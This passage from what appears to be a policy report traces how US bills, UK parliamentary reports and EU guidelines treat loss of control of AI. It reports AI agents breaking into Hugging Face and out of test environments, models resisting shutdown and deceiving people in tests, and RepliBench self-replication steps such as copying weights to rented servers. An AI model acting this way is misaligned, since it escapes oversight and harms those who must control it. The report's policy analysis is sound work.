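The bill requires two kinds of outside review. Every large developer must hire an auditor each year to check that it follows its own risk plan. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years must also hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough. If a developer planned to test its models for self-copying once a year, the auditor would check that it ran the test, and the verifier would judge whether once a year was enough.

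The verifier would report at least every six months and have access to unredacted records. It would judge safeguards acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill includes no method for comparing the two, so a verifier who expected a model to speed up cancer research could accept a chance of disaster that another verifier would refuse.

The arrangement also has practical weak points. Companies would choose and pay their own verifiers, though from a licensed list and under conflict-of-interest rules. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved willful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Companies would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the department licensed the first one with room for a client, so the requirement would never take effect if no suitable organization came forward.

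A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, renewable only on new findings. The company could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

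None of the Senate plans from 2024 and 2025 would have let officials keep a model off the market because it resisted shutdown in a test. The FRONTIER Act would allow this if the resistance amounted to an imminent catastrophic risk. But the secretary could choose not to act, and would serve a president who has dismissed warnings of an AI catastrophe.

The emergency section would also limit the government, because it would be the only legal basis on which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research group, had complained that officials were relying on "potentially legally questionable authorities" without due process for the company affected. The section would address part of that complaint, and it gives developers a reason to accept a shutdown power they might otherwise fight. Officials might still get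 around this limit by citing another reason for a restriction, such as export control.

### The argument over state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models as targets. States could still protect children, enforce consumer and civil rights laws against companies that use AI, and set rules for their own agencies.

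Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake." Roll Call reported that he objected because the draft would turn the current minimum into a maximum, so states couldn't respond to new dangers while Congress was stuck. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for covering catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts."

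These objections are stronger against the July bill because its preemption never expires, though they are weakened by the narrower group of laws it displaces. Several critics of the draft came to support the bill. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases called the FRONTIER Act "the strongest ai safety proposal to date," while another wanted Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

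That request points to a gap in the bill. The bill sets no delay for preemption, but the federal duty to publish a risk plan would begin a year after enactment, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. A state could lose the power to enforce its own rules months before the federal ones applied. The state might argue that an existing law imposes no "new" obligation, but Trahan's summary shows that the sponsors meant to displace existing laws too.

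Opponents of the draft included industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A single federal rule would be cheaper for companies to follow than several state ones, but few businesses welcome outside inspectors or a power to suspend their main product. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, defended the bill by saying that it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and spares startups.

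Democrats are divided. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act but called it "not perfect." Broadband Breakfast reports that Ted Lieu accepts preemption in principle but would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter rules. On November 19, after Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would preempt only weaker state laws, "to create a federal floor."

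If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, the July bill would override a state's 24-hour deadline, but Trahan's revision would not. Both would override a 15-day deadline. The revision would be a large concession for Obernolte, because a developer could again face stricter rules in several states at once.

### Which events came early enough

The July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, does not explain the FRONTIER Act's licensing system for verifiers. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that an agent built on its models had broken in during an internal test, and Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23. But the text from the U.S. House of Representatives is time-stamped 10:56 a.m. on July 22, so drafters could have changed a phrase after the disclosure but did not have time to design a licensing system.

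| Event | Date | Before the June draft? | Before the July bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California enacts its frontier model law | September 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Hawley and Blumenthal introduce S. 2938 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic announces Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability | Spring 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois legislators pass a frontier model bill | Spring 2026 | Yes | Yes |
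| OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | July 21, 2026 | No | By two days |
| Current and former laboratory staff issue public warnings | September 2026 | No | No |

The June draft is the best evidence against the break-in as a cause. It already required developers to manage catastrophic risks from models they used internally, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. Staff warnings came too late to affect either text.

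State laws are a stronger explanation. DLA Piper found that the draft's frontier sections "borrow heavily" from the laws in California and New York and from the Illinois bill, the only one of the three to require outside audits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also notes that the draft followed soon after the Illinois vote. The state laws gave Congress wording that state legislators had already tested. They also gave Republicans a reason to write about frontier models, because a federal law can't credibly replace state laws on a subject it doesn't cover.

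According to LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to sign on to a bill preempting state AI laws before he persuaded Trahan. She wrote that the announcement of Mythos motivated her to support it. Most likely, they made a trade in which Obernolte got preemption and Trahan got binding safety rules. The task force couldn't have made the same trade in 2024, when California's governor had just vetoed the state's first attempt at a frontier AI law and there was much less to preempt.

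Mythos explains Trahan's support better than it explains the language on loss of control. The alarm over that model was about hacking, which is mostly a misuse risk. The wording on evading control closely follows California's law, which predates Mythos. S. 2938 also predates it, so two senators from different parties had covered loss of control in detail before any of the events of 2026. New AI abilities probably made more members willing to sign, but much of the language came from the states.

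Houchin cited the break-in on the day the bill was introduced. By August 24, Subramanyam was asking for a committee vote in September and, because of the break-in, new language on containing AI systems, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

It also made loss of control look more like the subjects on which Congress has agreed before. In 2024, loss of control lacked the visible victims, existing laws and low cost to industry that later helped the Take It Down Act pass. By late July 2026, it had a named victim and state laws to copy. Developers already had to comply with one of those laws in California, so a similar federal duty would cost them less than it would have two years earlier.

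### The kill switch bill

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a statement from Lieu's office, says the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down." The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability.

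The order would depend on a "loss-of-control scenario," which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarized as a risky action by an AI model that its developer did not intend. Companies would have 15 days to report such an event. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for a company that ignored an emergency order.

Lieu described the bill as an answer to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails," but the bill probably wouldn't have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. As Broadband Breakfast pointed out, it covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system the company offers to others. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test with an unreleased model. The bill also applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned the operator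 at least $500 million in the previous year.

Exempting tests makes some sense, because companies need to provoke bad behavior to study it, and a law that treated every failed test as an emergency might discourage them from looking. But a model that breaks into another company's servers during a test is no longer contained, and the exemption doesn't account for that. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because its duty to report loss of control has no exception for tests.

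A kill switch is also physically limited to the servers the developer runs. If a model has copied its weights to someone else's machines, the switch won't stop the copy. The switch would therefore be most useful before the model had spread.

### September: new urgency and no vote

In early September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risks from their companies' products. Solender counted several new bipartisan efforts within about a week, and sponsors of older bills found a larger audience for them. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. They wrote after the staff warnings but gave the attacks by AI agents as their reason, saying the attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do to computer systems.

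The strongest proposal, a ban on superintelligence, came from the narrowest group. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on September 23. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the ban would cover AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. Development of advanced AI would stop until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

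The proposal would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, including deceiving people, modifying their own functions and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. The part about deception, if read broadly, could apply to models already in use, since some have deceived people in tests. Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI and acknowledged that some critics, including people in the industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to seek such an agreement. Even Steinhauser's group, which wants Congress to act on superintelligence, called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban.

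Solender observed that cooperation between the parties now comes mostly after crises, and gave the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022 as examples. The president and the leaders of both chambers also wanted those laws. Events had changed which AI measures members would sponsor, but in September 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. By the end of the month, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on household electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

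| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | A discussion draft; its frontier sections led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | In House committee; Trahan has summarized a revision but not published its text |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
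| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Not passed; the sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Not passed; it had no bill number when the sponsors unveiled it |

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that the kill switch bill could pass before then. Smith (2026) noted in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats are set to control both chambers from January. Johnson will then no longer control the House schedule, but President Trump will still be able to veto bills. Lieu is already drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would leave states free to go further.

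## How have British documents treated loss of control since 2016?

Britain has no counterpart to the FRONTIER Act, although its politicians have written about loss of control for a decade. A House of Commons select committee of five Conservatives, four Labour members and one Scottish National Party member published a report on AI on October 12, 2016, the same day the Obama White House published its own.

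The Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) noted that nobody had yet built a general AI comparable to human intelligence. It then quoted a warning by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever." The committee did not say whether it agreed.

The members were more concrete when discussing how to test software that keeps changing as it learns. Google DeepMind and Oxford academics were reportedly working on a "kill switch," code that would let people interrupt an AI system repeatedly without the system learning to "avoid or manipulate these interventions." A system that learns to avoid its off switch is a simple case of loss of control, so the report rates "explained" on the five-step scale. It rates no higher because the members thought it "too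 soon" for sector-wide rules and asked only for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

Researchers who study human extinction had suggested something similar, a commission like the one that examined in vitro fertilization in the 1980s. The Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists their joint submission from four groups, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The committee cited both institutes as evidence of Britain's "intellectual leadership," but its closing list of issues to monitor, which included bias, privacy and safety, did not mention existential risk. In WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), the committee's interim chair, Tania Mathias, said AI had "some way to go" before it resembled *Star Wars*.

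The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, was more dismissive. In April 2018 its AI committee wrote in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* that it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature." Yet one principle it proposed for a national AI code was that no AI should have the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings." The peers probably had weapons and manipulation in mind, but the words would also cover a model that deceives its developer.

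The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* criticized the peers for being so sure. It pointed out that Lord Kelvin had ruled out heavier-than-air flight eight years before the Wright brothers flew, and that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine."

### How the language rose in 2023

In September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, ministers went further than either committee. Boris Johnson's Conservative government said in its National AI Strategy, which was mostly about research, skills and growth, that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence," meaning a system whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Ministers promised to assess long-term AI safety across government, but they didn't explain how such a system might cause harm or ask anything of the companies that might build one.

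The next major statement came on March 29, 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper, a document that sets out proposed policy. The white paper called the existential risks of AGI "high impact but low probability." The government planned to leave AI to existing regulators, who would apply five general principles without a new law.

In autumn 2023, Sunak warned in a speech that, in the most extreme and unlikely cases, "humanity could lose control of AI completely." He then hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on November 1. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" and mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent."

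The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration. Loss of control therefore stayed in a text that had to be acceptable to governments with far less in common than Democrats and Republicans. But the signers promised research, evaluation and further meetings, and none of them had to pass a law or delay a model. The summit also commissioned the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report.

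The new language appeared between March and November under the same governing party. Better models are part of the explanation. The government's former chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, told a Commons committee in May 2023 that "everyone has been surprised" by what large models could do. Later that month, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the public statement on extinction risk. In June, Sunak's government put Ian Hogarth, an investor, in charge of its new taskforce on advanced models. He had written in April that "God-like AI" could be beyond human control and might destroy humanity.

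Competition between countries also encouraged British politicians to write about AI safety. Sunak had a diplomatic reason to do so, because Britain could not match American or Chinese spending on AI but could try to lead on governance. Members of the Commons science committee appealed to that ambition in August 2023, when they called for an AI bill and warned that without quick action other jurisdictions would "steal a march" and set the rules.

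Even at the summit, officials presented safety partly as a way to keep the technology's benefits. *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, the UK government's discussion paper for the event, gave loss of control its own section alongside misuse and harm to society. But it described the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI, which could permanently deny people those benefits.

### The twelfth challenge

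The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for a bill in *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report by six Conservatives, four Labour members and one Scottish National Party member. They organized the report around twelve challenges, starting with bias and privacy and ending with "the Existential challenge." Their sentence on that last challenge begins, "Some people think that AI is a major threat to human life." To address that possibility, the members said governance should include "protections for national security."

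Both halves of that sentence made agreement easier. A skeptical member could accept that some people held the belief and support protecting national security whether or not the belief was true. The remedy would also work better against a terrorist using a chatbot than against a model that resists its developer.

The members reported arguments on each side. Matt Clifford, who advised the government on AI, had said that models expected within two years could pose threats "that could kill many humans." The researcher Michael Cohen compared advanced AI to a button on Mars labeled "geopolitical dominance" that would kill everyone if pressed. Cohen said countries would not race to reach the button if they all understood what it did. Joelle Pineau of Meta objected that talk of AGI "takes the oxygen out of the room" for discussion of anything else.

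Earlier in the report, however, the members had told readers not to view AI as something that creates "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions." If AI did not create such machines, now or later, the twelfth challenge would hardly arise. A cross-party committee can more easily leave such a tension unresolved in a list than in a ranking. The members recommended that the government address all twelve challenges, so they could include the existential one without having to decide how much it mattered.

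The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee returned to the list in its final report, *Governance of AI*, published in May 2024, two days before Parliament dissolved for an election. Existential risk was still last on it. The committee advised against ignoring that risk but wanted policy to concentrate on the present. It was also worried by reports that some developers had not given the new AI Safety Institute access to models before release.

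### How likely did the Lords think catastrophe was?

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024) is the most careful British treatment of catastrophic risk. It gives a size and a likelihood for each category of risk, whereas most politicians mention a danger without saying how probable they think it is.

| Danger | Size | The peers' judgment in February 2024 |
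|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, terrorism, disinformation and synthetic child abuse images | Minor to moderate, meaning up to 200 deaths | The most immediate concerns over the next three years |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 1,000 deaths, or damage in the tens of billions of pounds | Not likely within three years, but not ruled out |
| Existential risk | Possibly billions of deaths | Almost certainly not within three years, and "highly likely" not within ten |

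The British scale of harm comes from the government's National Risk Register. An AI-assisted attack that killed 300 people would be "significant" on that scale but catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act, whose threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. Counts of how often the two countries' documents mention catastrophe are therefore not directly comparable.

British intelligence analysts use phrases such as "highly likely" for fixed ranges of probability. On their scale, the phrase means roughly 80 to 90 percent, so the peers' judgement that it was "highly likely" there would be no existential disaster by 2034 would leave a 10 to 20 percent chance of one. The peers can't have meant that, because they also called the likelihood a "remote chance," which is 5 percent or less on the same scale, so their estimates are less exact than they look.

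The peers listed loss of control as one of five ways a model could do harm. They said it could happen if people gradually handed over decisions to systems they no longer understood, or if a system pursued goals that conflicted with human welfare. They also found that there were no agreed warning signs for a "rapid and uncontrollable escalation of capabilities." They asked the AI Safety Institute to publish such signs "as an immediate priority," along with an assessment of how engineering advances could lead to catastrophe.

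The peers based their judgment that catastrophe was unlikely partly on evidence from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and also cited evidence from the government and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Developers know their models best, but they have a commercial interest in that judgment. The peers were aware of the general problem, and SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) quotes their warning that regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its own regulator, was a "real and growing" risk.

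Some of the peers' evidence also soon went out of date. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told them that language models could not make and execute long-term plans, and the peers wrote that agents able to roam the internet and carry out sophisticated attacks did not yet seem to exist. Less than three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack undermines one of the reasons for the peers' forecast about catastrophe, though it doesn't refute the forecast itself, because it killed nobody.

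The peers mainly advised the government to worry less about distant dangers. They thought it had become too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety" and should do more to pursue AI's opportunities and deal with near-term risks. They wrote that monitoring existential risk must not distract the government from "capitalising on opportunities."

### Growth becomes the priority

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the new government's legislative plans, said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation," but the accompanying list of bills didn't include one on AI.

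The AI Opportunities Action Plan followed in January 2025. Its fifty recommendations are mostly about data centers, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. The plan says the government must protect citizens from "the most significant risks presented by AI" but does not describe a system escaping control. Matt Clifford, the adviser who wrote it, had warned in 2023 about models that could kill many people. Ministers had asked him for a plan about opportunities, so the omission is better evidence of what he was asked to write than of what he believed. He did recommend continued support for the AI Safety Institute's research.

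In February 2025, days after Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve people misusing AI.

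| Text | Who had to accept it | Highest treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Commons robotics report, October 2016 | Ten MPs from three parties | Explained |
| Lords AI report, April 2018 | A cross-party committee of peers | Named |
| National AI Strategy, September 2021 | Conservative ministers | Named |
| AI white paper, March 2023 | Conservative ministers | Named |
| Commons interim report, August 2023 | Eleven MPs from three parties | Subject of a recommendation |
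| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Subject of a recommendation |
| Lords report on language models, February 2024 | A cross-party committee of peers | Subject of a recommendation |
| AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | Labour ministers | Absent |

The Action Plan has the lowest entry in the table, even though ministers needed no opposition votes for it. Parliament's cross-party committees at least mentioned loss of control in every report. Doing so is easier for committees because they can recommend research or monitoring without having to find the money or persuade a company to cooperate.

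### Did the work change too?

The Institute's staff kept working on loss of control after the minister stopped mentioning it. In April 2025, two months after the change of name, they published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself without permission. The tests cover steps such as renting a server, obtaining money, copying a model's weights off one computer and keeping the copy running on another.

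The best model the Institute tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. It did as well on the hardest versions of the tasks in nine groups. Models could already rent computers and copy weights past simple security, but they had trouble passing identity checks and keeping a copy running reliably. The Institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. That December, it reported that two newer models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time in its self-replication tests. These tests measure whether a model could copy itself if asked, not whether it would try on its own.

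In July 2025 the Institute also announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control, with contributions from companies and other governments. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a member of the Lords in January 2026 quoted the Institute's description of the worst case as a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems." The Institute's wording is blunter than anything in the Action Plan.

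The change of name therefore made little difference to research on loss of control, though work on bias lost official support. The Institute also publishes prominent results on misuse. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) described the Institute's finding that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest hacking test.

### Why loss of control has no place in the risk register

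The peers took their definition of catastrophe from the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment that departments use to prepare for emergencies. But the register's method makes it hard to include the risks the peers were discussing.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) explains the rules British officials follow when assessing risks. Officials must estimate how likely each event is, so they can't include a model copying itself to rented servers if they can't estimate the chance of it happening. They leave out emerging risks more than two years away and any that they consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. (The peers gave the 2023 horizons as two years for malicious risks and five for others.) Officials also treat AI as a chronic pressure that makes other problems worse, not as a sudden emergency.

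Loss of control can be left out even if nobody opposes an entry on it, because the form has no space for one. As a result, departments may not work out in advance who would detect such a copy, which agency would take charge and under what legal power it could be shut down.

The researchers also tried a method that starts with what a government would need to do in each scenario. In a pilot, they found that existing institutions could partly handle biological and cyber emergencies at short notice, but were less prepared for loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 government abilities they rated were indispensable, so a gap in any one of them could make the whole response fail. They rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and they call the results illustrative. The finding still fits the American pattern, in which dangers that an agency already handles get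 more detailed treatment.

### The language returns in 2026

Loss of control returned to parliamentary debate after the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in October 2025 of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control." The House of Lords Library's briefing on the warning included a section on autonomous AI and loss of control.

The Lords then discussed superintelligence several times in a month. On January 8, one peer asked for protection from its risks, "including extinction," and feared there might be only five years to act, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes debates. On January 29, Lord Tarassenko remarked on how hard it was to speak intelligently about the subject in the four minutes allowed (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). *A pause on superintelligent AI*, by lovkush, reproduces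 a speech suggesting that the government consider giving the Institute a basis in law and compelling companies to open their models for testing.

Other peers thought first of British business. According to Parallel Parliament, the Conservative Lord Ranger said on February 3 that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all," whereas Britain was in "a global battle" now. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reports that the minister said the government would stay vigilant and existing regulators would draw on the Institute's findings. Such speeches show what individual peers think and did not require anyone else's agreement.

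*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published that November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is better evidence of cross-party agreement. The committee has seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. It wrote that the risks of misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks might outpace people's ability to understand and limit them, and that AI agents had already "broken out of test environments" and entered government systems.

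The members identified ten gaps in British policy and made recommendations on each. Two directly concern loss of control. Developers have no enforceable duty to contain models they are training or using internally, and the government has no power to halt a model's deployment. The members also wanted legal powers of access to models, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They plan to examine a global convention on AI safety, which Britain could promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

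The title mentions growth because the members' argument was partly economic. They cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy, and argued that people and businesses won't adopt technology they don't trust. In 2021, before users had seen agents escape, American commissioners made much the same case for testing military AI. After a summer of publicized break-ins, the members could argue that escaping agents were damaging trust.

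### The bill that hasn't come

As of early December 2026, the government has not introduced the bill on powerful models that Labour promised in 2024. Members of the Lords have continued to ask about it. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that one cited a promise to "consult and legislate" on AGI and superintelligence. The November report says that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

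Ministers have not agreed among themselves either. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government, now led by Andy Burnham, was struggling to settle how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later the minister for AI, whom Burnham had given a seat in the cabinet, gave a speech on safety, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The minister spoke of crossing into "the age of super intelligence," called for machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge," and promised to "legislate wherever necessary." The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a package of measures the same day.

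The closest measure to the promised law is an amendment to a different bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the government proposed the new clause in mid-October. It would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Officials could choose whether to use this power, but the clause would not place a standing duty on every developer to submit a model before release.

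On December 6, eighteen days after the committee reported, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected such a duty. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Reynolds told the BBC that Britain might legislate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (reported by Constantin). Officials also fear that the Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Days before Reynolds spoke, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become normal.

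This is an unusual form of the competitiveness argument. American opponents of regulation worry about slowing their own companies, while Reynolds worried that companies, mostly based abroad, could withhold their products. California has imposed duties on frontier developers on its own, but many of them have their headquarters there. Britain's main leverage is its market, and the committee's Labour chair, Liam Byrne, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country.

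The access Reynolds wants to protect isn't secure without a law either. The Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, which the committee said does not guarantee access before release, and the Trump administration has already asked for American agencies to get access first.

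## How did loss of control enter European law?

Britain's business secretary worried that one country could not regulate frontier models without losing access to them. The European Union, with 27 member states and a much larger market than Britain's, took that risk. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, wherever they are based, to assess and reduce those models' risks. European politicians had written about losing control of AI since 2016, but the wording became weaker in two successive documents before it reached a law.

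### The survival of the species

Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist, wrote the first version of the European Parliament's report on robotics, the *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016). She warned that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades. Without preparation, she wrote, this could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps its ability to ensure the survival of the species. Her draft therefore reached "explained" on the five-step scale.

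The European Parliament's legal affairs committee cut nearly all of this. Its *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), finished that January, kept only the possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity." The full Parliament kept that sentence unchanged in the resolution it passed in February, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

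The committee also added two passages to Delvaux's draft. One called it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times." The other asked for research into the possible long-term risks of AI. Members had made control a principle while removing the reason to worry about it. The principle was easier to accept, because someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still want a nurse to be able to switch off a robot that is lifting a patient. It appears in the same paragraph as a warning about people growing emotionally attached to robots. On a strict reading, loss of control had fallen to the level of "named."

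The full Parliament also struck out a recital on robots replacing workers, which had suggested examining a tax on robots' work. It kept the sentence about AI surpassing people, which proposed no tax or duty.

The European Parliament passed the resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). The Commission did not have to follow it, but had to give reasons if it refused. Most of the text dealt with the more ordinary question of who should pay when a robot injures somebody.

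### Fifty-two experts and a footnote

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people to write ethics guidelines for AI. In slides for the Parliament, one of them, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society (Metzinger 2019). The group's rules called for consensus, with a vote only if that failed.

Its first version, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, came out that December with a section on "potential longer-term concerns." The experts gave three examples: conscious AI, AI that makes its own moral judgments, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. On the third, they explained in a footnote that a system that builds its own more powerful successor might lose its alignment with human values "even if its designers carefully implemented them," because nothing guarantees that the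 goals carry over from one version to the next. The experts thought such scenarios very unlikely from the standpoint of 2018, but wanted money spent on understanding them.

The section opened with a warning that it had "proven to be highly controversial" and that the members had not agreed on it. The members asked the public for comments. More than 500 people and organizations responded to the draft, and they were as divided on AGI as the experts.

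The final Guidelines of April 2019 still had a short paragraph recommending regular assessment of long-term concerns, but it no longer gave examples and was too general to commit anyone to studying loss of control. AGI and the other examples had moved to a footnote, which said that some people considered them long-term concerns and many others thought them unrealistic. The Guidelines also dropped the explanation of how a self-improving system might lose its alignment. The journalists Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that the section had "disappeared completely," which is too strong, since the heading and the general recommendation remained.

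This omission is easier to trace than most in official AI documents, because the experts raised the risk, explained it in a published draft, argued about it and then removed the explanation. Haggstrom (2019) adds in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that he and Metzinger worked together on some text late in the process, but the group did not use it.

### Who wanted it out?

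Metzinger blamed industry for much of what was wrong with the Guidelines. In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the text "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague." He used "ethics washing" to mean holding debates about ethics to delay or replace regulation. He also signed the Guidelines and called them the best in the world on their subject.

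The most detailed reply came from Smuha, the group's coordinator at the Commission, who wrote in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that members argued about AGI "until the last hour of the last meeting." They widely accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, but could not agree on whether AGI was one. The final text closely fits that disagreement, since its paragraph is general and its examples are in a footnote. Smuha also wrote that members' views on AGI often did not depend on whether they came from companies, academia or civil society.

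Klöver and Fanta's own reporting supports Smuha on this point. They wrote that two members threatened to leave the group if the long-term concerns stayed in: Virginia Dignum, an AI ethicist, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher. Both were academics, although Floridi had recently agreed to join a Google advisory board.

Smuha's other argument is less convincing. She wrote that because the group worked by consensus, no set of stakeholders could impose its views on the rest. Consensus does stop a few members from adding text, but it also lets them keep a passage out if they are determined. Any of the 52 members could have written a dissenting opinion, and none did. But the first page of the Guidelines says that members did not necessarily agree with every statement in it, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they thought of the footnote.

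### What became of the red lines

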